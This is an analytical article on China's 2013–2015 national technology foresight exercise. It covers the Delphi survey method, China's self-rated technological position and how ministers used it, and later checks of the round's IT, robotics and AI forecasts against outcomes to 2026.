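# China's National Technology Foresight of 2013–2015 and the 13th Five-Year Plan

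## What the 2013–2015 round was and how it was run

China's national technology foresight of 2013–2015 was a government exercise to identify which technologies would matter most to the country over the next ten years, and how far China stood from the world's best. The Ministry of Science and Technology commissioned it, and its policy institute, the Chinese Academy of Science and Technology for Development (CASTED), ran it and collected 116,000 questionnaires from experts. The results included a list of 280 key technologies in 14 fields, a shorter list of 100 for the whole nation, and a rating of 1,426 technologies against their foreign equivalents. Most of the public information on the method comes from two newspaper reports and a few sets of conference slides, and these sources disagree in places.

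### Foresight, five-year plans and the Delphi survey

Technology foresight is a systematic attempt to judge which technologies will matter in the coming decades, in order to guide public research spending. The Chinese term, *jishu yuce*, is also translated as "technology forecast", but foresight involves more than prediction. Yuan (2025), in *Navigating Expert-AI Synergy in Technology Foresight*, a CASTED presentation, treats participation and consensus as central, and describes the objective as a set of priorities that "reflect the will of the state" and can steer resources across society. On that view, a foresight exercise can succeed even if some of its forecasts are wrong, as long as ministries, institutes and companies end up working toward the same priorities.

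China needs such priorities because of the way it plans. Every five years the government issues a general plan for the economy and society, and more detailed plans for particular areas follow from it. One of these is the *National 13th Five-Year Plan for S&T Innovation* (2016), which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued for 2016–2020. The science ministry works under the State Council, and CASTED works under the ministry. The Japanese analyst 辻野 noted in *中国の技術予測活動の動向* (2015), while the round was still going on, that Wan Gang, then science minister, also headed CASTED. The ministry was therefore in charge of the whole round, including the survey.

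CASTED's main instrument was a Delphi survey, which *Technology Foresight surveys in China* (Tsujino and Yokoo, 2006) describes as putting the same questionnaire to many experts repeatedly to draw out a consensus. Japan has used the method for national foresight since 1971, and the Chinese questionnaires of the early 2000s followed the Japanese model. In the general procedure Yuan sets out, the organisers list candidate technologies, find the experts, run a first round, tally the answers and feed the results back. They then run a second round and test whether opinion has converged. An expert who gave an outlying answer can see that in the second round, and either move towards the group or stand firm. This procedure is likely to produce some convergence whether or not the group is right, so agreement in a Delphi survey is weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who had never seen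 each other's answers.

### Why CASTED calls it the fifth

Yuan (2022), in *History of S&T Foresight in China*, lists five national exercises, held in the 1980s, 1992–1995, 1997–1999, 2003–2005 and 2013–2015. The 1980s date is based as much on the creation of an office as on a survey. According to 陈 (2016), in *10年后，科技与你这样相遇*, a report in the newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, the State Science and Technology Commission set up a forecasting bureau in the early 1980s to support its five-year plans.

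Other writers count the rounds from different dates. *Foresight for Policymaking* (Mu 2017), a presentation by a policy researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, includes a table of projects that starts in 1992 and lists the 2013–2015 round as the ministry's fourth. Tsujino and Yokoo regarded the surveys that began in 2002 as the first national-level surveys linked to science planning, which would make the 2013–2015 round the ministry's second.

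Sources differ even on the dates of the previous exercise. Mu gives 2002–2003, Yuan gives 2003–2005, and the abstract of *National technology roadmapping of China* gives 2003–2006. The likely reason is that the ministry covered its fields in batches of three, and each writer may have dated a different part of the work. Tsujino and Yokoo date the first batch to 2002–2004 and the second to 2004–2005, and the third began in autumn 2005.

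### From 10,000 technologies to 100

Mu, citing Wang Ge of CASTED, gives the fullest account of the procedure. The work was organized under a leading group, with an overall research group and a research group for each field. It had three steps, each meant to end in a report: an evaluation of China's current technological level, the foresight itself, and the selection of key technologies. The timeline runs from January 2013 to October 2015 and includes two survey rounds. This agrees with 辻野, who placed the evaluation in 2013 and the Delphi survey in 2014, with selection due by 2015. At an interim meeting in Beijing in February 2014, experts from the fields presented their comparisons of Chinese and foreign technology.

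CASTED arranged the material on three levels: fields, subfields and single technologies. The number of fields grew during the exercise. 辻野 counted 12 in early 2015: the nine from the previous exercise plus earth observation and navigation, the oceans, and transport. Mu gives "13 fields (12+1)", the addition being urbanisation. The newspapers reported 14. The fourteenth probably came from splitting "resources and environment", which is a single field on Mu's list. 沈 (2016), reporting on a Shanghai foresight conference for the city's newspaper *Wenhui Bao*, names resources among the new fields, and the other new names match those on Mu's list.

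The selection itself went in stages, which Mu numbers as six steps.

| Stage | Technologies left | Share kept from the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Collection of proposals | over 10,000 | |
| First selection | 2,087 | about 21% |
| Adjustment of the list | 1,737 | 83% |
| Measurement and choice | 428 | 25% |
| Key technologies of the fields | 280 | 65% |
| Key technologies of the nation | 100 | 36% |

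The newspapers leave out the figures of 1,737 and 428, so they describe CASTED as going straight from 2,087 candidates to 280. Yuan's history gives 2,035 technologies for the round instead of 2,087, without an explanation. The technologies may simply have been counted at a different time.

Two cuts eliminated most of the technologies. CASTED discarded about four fifths of the proposals to make its first list of candidates, and no account explains who made that cut or on what grounds. The survey results presumably counted most in the other large cut, from 1,737 to 428, since Mu describes it as a step of measuring and choosing. The next step left 280 technologies, an average of exactly 20 per field. That could be chance, or it could reflect a quota, in which case a strong field would have lost technologies that would have survived in a weaker one.

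Mu also shows a sample of field-level results for eight technologies from one subfield, listed by code number. Each has scores for importance, level of research and development, and restriction by patents, and a target of either "ahead" or "parallel". All eight score between 88 and 98 for importance. The three with the target "ahead" have the highest research levels (78, 79 and 90) and the lowest importance scores. The sample is very small and Mu does not explain the scales, but in these eight cases the experts or organisers seem to have aimed for leadership where China was already strong, and for parity in the technologies rated most important.

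For the final list CASTED used four criteria, which 陈 names as scientific character, advancement, importance and feasibility. Mu spells them out:

- Scientific: the technology lies at a key frontier of world science or at the core of global competition.
- Advanced: China can take a leading role in it.
- Important: it makes a significant and unique contribution to the economy, the environment or people's livelihoods.
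- Feasible: China can develop it or bring it into industrial use within ten years.

The thresholds for importance were 30, 50 and 100 billion (evidently yuan) in economic value, and 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion (probably people) in social benefit. A technology also had to be one in which China could lead, and even a very important one could fail on that requirement alone, so the national list is not a ranking of the world's most important technologies.

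The huge survey informed the earlier stages, but a much smaller expert panel met to make the final choice of 100. 陈 reports that 40 of these were classed under major breakthroughs and 60 under major benefits. The date of the decision is unclear. Mu's timeline ends in October 2015, but Wang Hongguang of CASTED told the Shanghai conference in May 2016 that the 100 had yet to be chosen. CASTED had chosen them by 2 August, when 陈's article appeared.

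The round also produced China's first lists of disruptive and "non-consensus" technologies. Disruptive technologies are those that could change the existing state of science, the economy or the environment and greatly affect people's lives, such as cancer vaccines. Non-consensus technologies are those that only a few countries or scientists pursue and that most experts have not yet accepted, such as the control of cell ageing. It makes sense to handle these separately because a Delphi survey is designed to find agreement, so an idea that most respondents doubt will score badly, however important it may prove.

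### The size of the survey

The headline figures are 116,000 questionnaires and some 30,000 experts. 沈 quotes Wang Hongguang as saying that 31,000 experts from industry, universities and research institutes took part. 陈 reports over 30,000 *renci*, or "person-times", a unit that counts someone who takes part twice as two. The two numbers are so close that they are almost certainly the same count, with the unit lost in one of the reports. If so, 31,000 is an upper limit on the number of people. If every respondent answered in both rounds and CASTED counted each round separately, there were about 15,500 of them. 陈 also repeats the claim that this was the largest survey of its kind anywhere, which is hard to assess without knowing how many individuals took part.

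The 116,000 forms and 31,000 participations work out to about 3.7 forms per participation, perhaps because each form covered a single technology and experts filled in a few for the technologies they knew. Neither newspaper explains what a form contained. If each form did cover one technology, each of the 2,087 candidates received about 56 forms on average, or 67 if CASTED surveyed only the 1,737 that remained after adjustment. If the total covers two rounds of equal size, those averages fall to about 28 and 33 forms per round.

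Those numbers are respectable, though less impressive than 116,000. In the earlier survey that Tsujino and Yokoo describe, 929 experts answered the second round, between 130 and 180 in each of six fields, on a total of 483 topics. If most of them answered on most topics in their field, each topic received more opinions than in the 2013–2015 survey. The later survey had more respondents, but CASTED spread them over many more technologies.

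Wang also reported that the round had ten times as many experts as its predecessor and 2.6 times as many candidate technologies. The second ratio is consistent with Yuan's figure of 794 technologies for the 2003–2005 exercise. The first implies about 3,100 experts in the earlier exercise, but *National technology roadmapping of China* gives 1,400. Counting invited experts might explain the difference, since Yang, Gong and colleagues (2004) report in *Technology foresight and critical technology selection in China* that the organisers invited more than 1,300 for the first three fields alone.

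This was the first of the national exercises to use an online survey, which helps to explain the growth. CASTED supplemented it with other methods, 16 by Wang's count. 陈's list includes brainstorming, expert forums, site visits, scenario analysis, data mining and the analytic hierarchy process, which weights several criteria by comparing them in pairs. It also includes patent analysis and bibliometrics (the statistical study of publications), which could show where research was active without relying on anyone's opinion. Neither newspaper explains how much weight these methods were given when their results conflicted with the survey's.

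### Gaps in the published method

Neither the newspaper reports nor the CASTED and Academy slides reproduce the questionnaire. Mu lists seven subjects from it: time of realisation, cost, approach to research and development, source of funding, links with other fields, restriction by patents, and target. A model questionnaire in Yuan's slides has 14 items, including the gap between China and the leading countries, but Yuan does not present it as the form used in 2013–2015. Mu attributes the rating of China's position to the evaluation step, which began before the Delphi survey, and his seven subjects do not include the gap. The rating may therefore not reflect the views of all 30,000 participants.

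The same accounts give no response rate and no breakdown of respondents by round. Yang and colleagues did publish a response rate for the earlier survey, in which 46.8% filled in the second-round questionnaire. A low second-round rate can look like consensus if the dissenters have stopped answering, and without the figures nobody outside CASTED can rule this out for the 2013–2015 round.

The most serious gap in the accounts is the make-up of the panels. 辻野 mentions specialists from universities and research institutes, and researchers and managers from industry, but gives no proportions. Nor do the other accounts show how many respondents worked on the technology they were rating and so stood to gain from its selection. Chinese practitioners knew of this danger. 辻野 summarises a guide to technology roadmaps, published by Shanghai's science policy institute in 2013, which advises organisers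 to consider experts' research areas and rivalries when choosing them, so that these do not sway a Delphi survey too strongly. It is unknown whether CASTED applied a similar rule to its national survey.

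## How experts rated China's position

The best-known result of the 2013–2015 round is its rating of 1,426 Chinese technologies against their foreign equivalents. Experts classed each technology as leading (*lingpao*), running alongside (*bingpao*) or following (*genpao*). Officials sum up the results as "three runs coexist", meaning that China has technologies in all three classes. That would be true of almost any large industrial country, so the share in each class is more informative.

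陈 gives the figure of 1,426 but no percentages. The percentages come from Wang Hongguang's talk at the Shanghai conference in May 2016. 沈 quotes Wang as saying that China would score about 68 if the United States scored 100, and that 30% of China's "research teams" were running alongside and 54% were following. In this quotation, the percentages describe teams, not technologies. Wang gave no figure for leading, so the usual 16% is the remainder after subtracting the other two percentages from 100%.

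The reference to research teams is probably a mistake by Wang or the reporter, because Mu gave very similar percentages for technologies in June 2017. The table compares the two versions.

| | Wang's percentages (May 2016), applied to 1,426 technologies | Mu's count (June 2017) |
|---|---|---|
| Leading | 16%, or about 228 | 17%, or 195 |
| Running alongside | 30%, or about 428 | 31%, or 355 |
| Following | 54%, or about 770 | 52%, or 599 |
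| Total | 1,426 | 1,149 |
| Score (United States = 100) | 68 | 68.4 |

CASTED did not publish the counts in the middle column. They are calculated from the percentages, on the assumption that Wang was talking about technologies, that the percentages cover all 1,426 of them, and that every technology outside the two classes Wang named was a leading one. Even if these assumptions are right, rounding could shift the counts for "alongside" and "following" by about seven technologies each, and the count for "leading" by about 14.

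Mu does not explain why the total is 1,149. Rounding cannot account for the difference in percentages, since Mu's counts work out at 30.9% alongside and 52.1% following. Mu's technologies may be a subset of the 1,426, in which case China's position was weaker than average in the 277 missing ones, with about 12% leading and 62% following. The two sets of figures could also come from different stages of the work. The discrepancy makes little practical difference, because in both sets China led in about one technology in six and followed in slightly more than half.

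According to Mu, the evaluation also found that the gap between China and the advanced countries had generally narrowed since 2006, but that China still lagged behind the United States, Japan and Germany in turning basic research into advanced technology.

### Was it the first such rating?

The ministry had already asked about China's technical level in its survey of the early 2000s, as one of 17 items on the questionnaire. Tsujino and Yokoo report that the respondents put China five years behind the leading countries in about 90% of topics. 陈 includes the later rating in a list of "firsts", as the first time China had organised experts to measure its distance from foreign technology quantitatively, which is wrong if taken literally.

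Respondents rated 21 of the 483 topics as level with the leaders, including Chinese-language information processing, genome sequencing and the manufacture of nanocomposite materials. Advanced manufacturing received the lowest ratings, with 70% of its topics five years behind and 30% six to ten years behind.

The Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's largest scientific research organisation, had already used a three-way scale in its own foresight survey of 2003–2005. Experts could answer that China led the world, was close to world level or trailed it. The Academy scored these answers as 1, 0.5 and 0 and averaged them for each topic. China's highest topic score was 0.31 in information and communications and 0.60 in materials, while the top country in a field normally scored at least 0.7.

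What the 2013–2015 round added was mostly scale. The single score against the United States may also have been new.

China probably narrowed its gap with the leaders between the ministry's two surveys, which fits what Mu reports, but the size of the change is much less certain. In the early 2000s about 4% of topics were level with the leaders, and a decade later 46–48% were level or ahead. However, the two surveys covered different technologies, and the earlier one measured the gap in years while the later one used classes. The earlier results also contain nothing between "level" and "five years behind", so it is unclear how a technology two years behind would have been classified. If the later survey counted such technologies as running alongside, some of the apparent progress reflects only the change of scale.

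### What the ratings can and cannot show

Neither the newspapers nor Mu's slides give the boundaries between the classes. "Running alongside" could mean within one year of the best foreign work, or within three. Because more than 80% of the technologies are in the lower two classes, a small change in that definition could reclassify many of them.

The score of 68 is also hard to interpret. The Academy's formula gives one point for each leading technology, half a point for each one alongside and nothing for the rest. It would give China 32 out of 100 on Mu's counts. CASTED's figure of 68.4 must therefore come from a different calculation, perhaps from experts' estimates of China's level in each technology as a percentage of the American one. Without CASTED's formula, a reader can tell that it placed China well behind the United States, but not what a gap of 32 points means in years or capability.

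The choice of the United States as the benchmark is easier to defend. In the Academy's survey, experts ranked the United States first, sometimes jointly, in 367 of 409 topics. Japan was first in only 24, but half of those were in materials. Comparing China with the United States alone would therefore understate how far China was from the frontier in that field.

Experts may also have differed in what they were rating, because a country's research on a technology can be much better than its manufacturing. Tsujino and Yokoo describe this in nanomaterials, where the earlier survey rated Chinese basic research as level with the best but the application to integrated circuits as well behind. An expert who had to put nanomaterials in one class would have needed to decide which of these to rate, and two well-informed people could reasonably have decided differently.

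The shares also ignore importance. A minor process in which China leads counts as much as a critical component in which it follows. CASTED had importance scores from the survey and could have published weighted shares, but the public figures are simple counts. The shares also depend on how the organisers divided up the subject matter. If they had split one technology in which China follows into three, the "following" share would have risen without any change in China's position.

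Experts were judging their own fields, which could have biased their ratings in either direction. Those hoping for money to catch up had a reason to report a large gap. But the national list was open only to technologies in which China could lead, which gave experts a reason to be optimistic.

A survey of chip-design specialists gives some idea of how such a bias might be measured. In *Measuring the U.S.-China Innovation Gap*, Anderson, Naughton and colleagues (2013) asked specialists in China and the United States how innovative their own country's leading teams were. They also asked everyone to rate two hypothetical teams, to measure how generously each person used the scale. Correcting for these differences lowered the ratings of both countries and widened the gap between them. After the correction, 65% of the Chinese respondents' ratings of China fell in the bottom two of five levels.

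On average, Chinese respondents to the same survey thought their leading teams needed 40 months to reach the existing world frontier and 55 months to catch up with it as it moved. Anderson and colleagues contrast these figures with the usual estimate of about two years. The averages leave out the 21% of Chinese respondents who thought China would never catch up.

The survey received only 68 complete responses from the United States and 83 from China, with a response rate of about 4%, so it is weak evidence about chip design and weaker evidence about anything else. But it does show that experts' unadjusted ratings can overstate their own country's position, and that organisers can check for this with little effort. Neither Wang nor Mu mentions a comparable correction in the 2013–2015 round.

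### The case for asking experts

Despite these problems, Anderson and colleagues favoured expert surveys over measures based on research spending, patents, science graduates and journal citations. They argued that these are inputs to innovation or intermediate products of it, and that a country can have plenty of all four without making better goods. Experts can consider things that databases barely record, such as whether a process works reliably in production or whether a company is keeping its best work secret.

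CASTED makes a similar argument. Yuan concedes that relying on expert opinion brings personal bias into foresight, but calls it "almost unimaginable" to judge new technologies by quantitative methods alone. CASTED has an interest in this view, since running expert surveys is part of its job. But the argument is reasonable, particularly for very new technologies, which have few papers or patents to count.

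*中国工程科技2040技术预见方法体系及其应用* (周, 张 and colleagues, 2024) describes a later Chinese foresight study of engineering to 2040 that relied mainly on experts and used data analysis to support them. The study put more than 900 technologies in 11 fields through two Delphi rounds.

Averaging over CASTED's large panel removes most of the random error in individual ratings, but it cannot correct any optimism about China, or ignorance of what foreign companies are doing, that the experts share. The rating is therefore most useful as a broad picture of how informed people in China saw their country's position in the mid-2010s. It is also probably better at separating strong fields from weak ones than at measuring China's exact distance from the United States, because a general bias would affect all fields alike. The newspapers and Mu's slides, however, give only national totals, not ratings by field.

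### How ministers used the result

By 2017, officials and state media routinely used the running metaphor to describe China's progress. That October, the state news agency Xinhua described a country moving from catching up to running alongside and even leading, in *“黄金五年”书写大国创新奇迹* (2017). It did not say what share of technologies fell into each class.

Wan Gang, still science minister, spoke of the "three runs" at a press conference on 26 February 2018. In the account carried by CATAS, an agricultural research academy, he described a "historic new stage" in which the three runs coexisted while leading and running alongside became more and more common. He did not cite percentages. His supporting figures were China's rankings of second in the world for scientific papers and citations, and first for patent applications and research staff, the sort of indicators that an expert rating is meant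 to improve on. He also did not mention a second rating, which would be needed to show that the upper two classes had grown.

Two weeks later, Wan told reporters that China had gone from being a follower to a leader, according to TRT World's *China has become a world leader in sci-tech innovation* (2018). The rating does not support this as a general statement, since following was still the largest class in Mu's figures, presented nine months earlier. In February Wan had claimed leadership only in "several fields", and some of the change may be due to the outlet's paraphrase.

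### China's position now

Several more recent assessments date from 2025 and 2026. The closest in method is *中国制造业十大重点领域突破发展成效评估* (王, 尤 and colleagues, 2026), which reviews the ten priority areas of Made in China 2025, the industrial plan that the State Council issued in 2015. It divides these areas into 16 industries and assesses each as of the end of 2024. The review was a Chinese Academy of Engineering project that involved 26 academicians, more than 500 other experts and over 60 meetings.

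| Level | Industries |
|---|---|
| World-leading (5) | Information and communications equipment; marine engineering equipment and high-tech ships; rail equipment; new-energy vehicles; power equipment |
| World-advanced (2) | Space equipment; fuel-efficient vehicles |
| Some gap (8) | Integrated circuits and their production equipment; high-end machine tools; robots; aviation equipment; agricultural equipment; new materials; biopharmaceuticals; high-performance medical devices |
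| Large gap (1) | Operating systems and industrial software |

Nine of the 16 industries, or 56%, are still behind, almost the same as the "following" share from a decade earlier. The two shares cannot be compared because they come from very different lists. The planners deliberately chose industries that mattered to the country and that market forces alone were unlikely to bring up to standard, so the industries were never a representative sample. China has also made progress since 2015. 王 and colleagues report that its share of new shipbuilding orders rose from 30% in 2015 to 74% in 2024, and that its annual sales of new-energy vehicles rose from 330,000 to almost 13 million.

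Unlike the 2013–2015 round, the review explains its criteria, which makes the ratings easier to check. The experts considered market influence, technological competitiveness and supply chain security. For market influence, they distinguished between first place in the world, a place in the top four and anything lower. An industry's level therefore partly reflects its sales, where China's huge home market gives it an advantage that has little to do with technology.

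Chinese experts might also be generous about a Chinese plan. One rough check is the 2025 evaluation by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body to the US Congress, which 王 and colleagues summarise. The commission judged that China had met its core targets in biopharmaceuticals and advanced medical devices, where the Chinese experts still saw a gap. It thought China had fallen somewhat short of its targets in rail equipment, which the Chinese experts rated as world-leading. These verdicts can both be right, because meeting a target is not the same as matching the best in the world. But the comparison shows no sign that the Chinese panel was consistently more generous.

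Studies of scientific publications put China much further ahead. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, tracks which countries produce the most influential research on technologies it considers critical. ITIF's *How China Is Outperforming the United States in Critical Technologies*, from September 2025, used ASPI's data to show that China led in 57 of 64 technologies and the United States in the other seven. In energy and environment, China had 46% of the top publications and the United States had 10%.

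You (2025) reported in *China leads research in 90% of crucial technologies* that the institute's next edition put China first in 66 of 74 technologies, or 89%, the same share as in the previous edition. The ranking is based on the most-cited 10% of papers from 2020 to 2024, according to BB.LV's *China Dominates the U.S. in Nearly 90% of Key Technologies* (2025). The "90%" in the headlines is therefore the share of these technologies in which China produces more highly cited research than any other country, and it does not measure whether Chinese products are better.

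Another citation-based study, *Research Fronts 2025*, found the United States and China closer together. Two bodies of the Chinese Academy of Sciences produced it with the analytics company Clarivate. According to China Daily's *China narrows scientific research lead held by United States* (2025), the study ranks the United States slightly ahead overall, first in five of 11 broad fields and second in the other six. China was strong in chemistry and materials, physics and information science, but fourth in clinical medicine and fifth in astronomy. Much of the difference from ASPI's results is probably due to the subjects covered, since a list of critical technologies leaves out most of astronomy and much of medicine.

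The engineers' ratings match the publication counts most closely on energy. The engineers place power equipment and new-energy vehicles among China's five world-leading industries, and Chinese researchers dominate the related literature. The ratings and counts differ widely on aviation and machine tools. ITIF lists advanced aircraft engines among the technologies that ASPI thinks China is at high risk of monopolising, and reports that China leads the United States by 56 percentage points in publications on high-specification machining. Yet 王 and colleagues put both industries in the "some gap" group, noting that China has no complete aviation supply chain of its own and that foreign companies still dominate the high end of the machine-tool market.

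These findings can all be true. A country may publish highly cited papers on turbine blades many years before it builds an engine that airlines will buy, and it may never build one. Companies also have good reason not to publish the knowledge that makes their products hard to copy, so a country whose strength lies in its firms will look weaker in a count of papers. On this reading, the publication studies are partly an early indicator of where Chinese industry may be in ten years and partly an overestimate of where it is today.

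Slow conversion of research into products, the weakness Mu reported from the original evaluation, would widen the difference further. There is some evidence that a related problem persisted. *国家科技竞争力测度、演进与国际比较*, a comparison of 34 countries with data up to 2022, rates China's overall scientific and technological strength as high but finds China far behind the main powers on indicators of output quality. It identifies weak effectiveness, the "process" part of its input-process-output model, as the main thing holding China back.

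## The forecasts for information technology and AI, and how they turned out

The fullest public source for the round's forecasts is the August 2016 article by 陈, which describes the China that experts expected to see in ten years, a period that has now ended. Few of the forecasts include a number or a date, and some could hardly have turned out wrong. Many use the word *youwang*, which can mean anything from "may" to "is expected to".

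Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide most of the evidence on outcomes in *Review and Prospect of the Development of China's New-Generation Information Technology Industry*, which covers 2015 to 2025. They write about Chinese industry in a Chinese journal and are plainly proud of its record, but they also discuss its weaknesses in chips and software at length, which makes the successes they report easier to believe.

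### Supercomputers and satellite navigation

The forecast for supercomputers is one of the most precise, although the newspaper misprinted it. 陈 starts from Sunway TaihuLight, a Chinese machine that had just topped the world ranking as the first to exceed 10¹⁷ operations a second. In ten years, according to the article, Chinese computers would be ten times as fast, at "100 trillion" operations a second, or "E-class". But 100 trillion is 10¹⁴, a thousandth of TaihuLight's speed. E-class, or exascale, means 10¹⁸, which matches "ten times as fast". The newspaper printed one wrong Chinese character, *wan* (ten thousand) instead of *yi* (a hundred million), and repeated the error in the graphic beside the article.

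China has built the exascale computers that the experts forecast. Wu and colleagues name three systems, which use three families of Chinese processors: Tianhe-3, Sunway OceanLight and one from the company Sugon. They count China among the first countries to use exascale computing commercially.

A tenfold increase in ten years was a modest forecast. It works out to about 26% a year, slower than the fastest machines had improved over the previous decades. The main risk was probably political, because China could lose access to foreign processors and need its own. China's progress toward supplying its own processors is more impressive than the speed alone.

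Forecasters also expected BeiDou, the Chinese counterpart of GPS, to serve the whole world by 2020, with positions accurate to within 10 metres. Wu and colleagues report that more than 30 African countries now use BeiDou for work such as farming and water management, with an accuracy of less than a metre.

### 5G and the mobile internet

CASTED put the mobile internet among its 60 "major benefit" technologies. It forecast that research on 5G, new forms of Wi-Fi and links between devices would lead to breakthroughs in connected vehicles, smart homes and smart cities. 陈 gives no user numbers or years for these forecasts, so only their general direction can be checked.

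The 5G forecast was right about the direction of development. China issued its first 5G licences in 2019 and had 4.758 million base stations by November 2025, which Wu and colleagues describe as the largest 5G network in the world. Chinese organisations hold over 40% of the patents that companies have declared essential to the 5G standard.

Kennedy largely agrees in *China's High-Tech Drive in 10 Charts*, a commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS, and credits China with leadership in 5G. In 3GPP, the body that writes the technical standards for mobile networks, Chinese experts head more working groups than experts from any other country, and Huawei contributes more to 5G standards than any other organisation. Kennedy adds that these counts may overstate China's role, because older American and European telecoms organisations still have great influence over the core of the technology.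 China still depends on foreign suppliers for high-end digital chips and some radio components, according to Wu and colleagues.

The experts also took little risk with their 5G forecast, because the mobile industry had been introducing a new generation of networks about once a decade and 5G was next. China's large role in writing the standard would have been harder to forecast, and 陈 does not report that the experts forecast it.

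### Robots

The round had two forecasts for robots, and the one about industrial robots had a five-year deadline, or about 2021. By then, Chinese products would perform at an advanced international level, and manufacturers would be using them on a large scale to make aircraft, spacecraft, high-speed trains, ships, cars, construction machinery and new-energy equipment.

The forecast of performance failed. The Chinese Academy of Engineering's review of the Made in China 2025 industries still put robots in its "some gap" group at the end of 2024, three years after the deadline. The forecast of large-scale use did much better. Wu and colleagues report that China has been the world's largest buyer of industrial robots for 11 years in a row and has 470 robots per 10,000 workers, far above the world average. These figures show how much Chinese factories have automated, but they include foreign robots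 and so don't measure the quality of Chinese ones.

The other forecast was that robots would be as common in ten years as the internet was in 2016, when hundreds of millions of people in China were online. One industrial robot for every 21 workers is a lot, but robots are still far less common than the internet was then. Wu and colleagues describe intelligent robots as only now moving from demonstrations into commercial services and factory work.

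The experts may have meant only that robots would be widely used in manufacturing, services, medicine and defence, as 陈 goes on to explain. If so, they were at least partly right, and the comparison with the internet was only a figure of speech.

### Forecasts too vague to check

Several other forecasts give no measure of success, or one so loose that almost any result would satisfy it.

| Forecast | Difficulty | Nearest evidence from Wu and colleagues |
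|---|---|---|
| Information will travel at close to the speed of light | Radio signals already did; the experts may have meant data rates | Gigabit fibre networks cover every Chinese city |
| People may go online through street lights | A single trial might count | Fibre, 5G and satellite networks have all grown, with no mention of street lights |
| Smart cars may see major breakthroughs | No level of automation or number of cars | A Chinese-led standard for communication between vehicles has won international acceptance |
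| Scientists will explore an "organic" interface between brain and computer | Any research at all would count | Several dozen clinical cases with implanted devices; trials of external ones |

The forecast about street lighting is the one in the table most likely to have been wrong. If many Chinese cities offered internet access through their street lamps, a review of the decade's networks would probably mention it.

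Even a forecast with figures can be hard to use. 陈 reports that tiny sensors would form a world market of $2.7–6.2 trillion by 2025. China's entire electronics manufacturing industry had revenue of 17.6 trillion yuan (about $2.5 trillion) in 2025, and world sales of sensors alone cannot plausibly have exceeded that. The range may have been an estimate of the wider economic benefits of sensors that someone mistook for sales.

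### The small place of AI

陈's article never mentions artificial intelligence by name. AI was not one of the 14 fields, and the closest topics in the article are robots, smart cars, "smart medicine" and intelligent care for the elderly.

The full list of 100 national key technologies does not seem to be public, and 陈 names only some of them, so an AI technology could easily have been among the rest, or among the 280 for the separate fields. But neither the organisers nor the reporter thought AI worth presenting to newspaper readers as a main finding.

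None of 陈's six examples of disruptive and non-consensus technologies is from information technology. Four are from biology and two from energy. The disruptive examples are cancer vaccines, super batteries and organs grown from stem cells. The non-consensus examples, which most experts did not yet accept, are control of cell ageing, everyday use of hydrogen energy, and synthetic life. Elsewhere in the article, however, 陈 calls tiny sensors disruptive for manufacturing, so information technology was not entirely absent from this part of the exercise.

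AI was already a recognized field in China at the time. In *2015年信息科学热点回眸*, a review of information science in 2015, Liu (2016) picked it as one of six areas with important research and breakthroughs, alongside subjects such as communications and smartphones. AI would also have easily passed the round's economic test. CASTED selected 30 technologies that it expected to be worth 100 billion yuan each, and by the end of 2024 China's AI industry was worth more than 900 billion yuan.

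The timing is a partial excuse. CASTED ran its main survey in 2014, so the questionnaire could not have included the Transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, which dates from 2017. But the non-consensus list could arguably have included the idea that a neural network might acquire general abilities by training on ever more data, since few experts believed it then. By 2020 China's Ministry of Science and Technology was running its own major AI project. The ministry's *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度项目申报指南* gives the aim as first drawing level with the leaders and then leading.

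### The Academy of Engineering's survey to 2035

Like CASTED, the Chinese Academy of Engineering and the National Natural Science Foundation gave AI little prominence in their own foresight project. It began in 2015, covered 11 fields and looked ahead to 2035. An, Li and colleagues (2017) report the results for one field in *Technology Foresight on China's Information and Electronics Engineering Science and Technology*.

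The project ran a Delphi survey in two rounds, in August–October 2015 and May–July 2016. The first questionnaire covered 51 technologies. The organisers then merged 13 of them into other items, deleted two and added three, which left 39 for the second round. The experts therefore answered a somewhat different set of questions in the second round, whereas a textbook Delphi survey repeats the same ones.

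An and colleagues classed an item as a "critical applied technology" only if it ranked in the top five both for its importance as a technology and for its importance to the economy, society and defence. The three that qualified were big data, advanced computing, and a network joining satellites with systems on the ground. These were also the most important general-purpose technologies. Big data was the only one they identified as potentially disruptive.

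The experts picked data and computing power, two of the main ingredients of modern AI, but not AI itself. A government that followed the ranking would still have funded much of what AI companies later needed.

The changes between the rounds are more worrying, because they may not have come from experts learning from one another, as an organiser would hope. Big data rose from 21st place to first for importance as a technology, and the satellite–ground network rose from 18th to third for importance in use. An and colleagues note that the second round fell in the first year of the 13th Five-Year Plan, when people in every field were holding intensive discussions and "unifying their thinking".

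The experts also raised their score for China's research on the satellite–ground network by a third, from 26.36 to 35.29. An and colleagues link the rise to the government's new internet strategy and major science projects. But new policies do not normally improve a country's research that much in nine months, so some respondents were probably rating what they now expected China to achieve.

Advanced computing is a similar case. The experts moved the year they expected China to master it from 2031 to 2026. An and colleagues partly attribute this optimism to China's high level of research in the area, but the score for that level fell from 57.14 to 51.12 between the rounds. The success of TaihuLight at about the time of the second round may explain the new date better. 陈 also gave 2026 as the date for an exascale machine.

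The Academy has since changed its mind about AI. *Methodology System and Application of Technology Foresight* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the Academy's next survey, which looks ahead to 2040 and includes a group of quantum and AI technologies among its 21 disruptive ones. In July 2025 the Academy also published a list of almost 300 technologies that it expects to become centres of AI development within five to ten years, according to CGTN's *Chinese Academy of Engineering unveils list of key emerging AI technologies* (2025). The list includes multimodal models, which handle images and sound as well as text, and general-purpose agents, both of which were already well known by then.

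### Chinese AI in 2026

China is strongest in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Wu and colleagues report that Chinese models took nine of the top ten places in a July 2025 ranking on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open-weight models. People around the world have downloaded models such as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen more than 100 million times.

China still had a strong position in these models at the end of 2026, but the best models overall came from American companies, and the best Chinese open-weight models were some months behind.

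Chinese models have also done well in mathematics. In November 2025 DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, an open-weight model that reached gold-medal level on the problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. None of the forecasts in 陈's article describes a similar ability.

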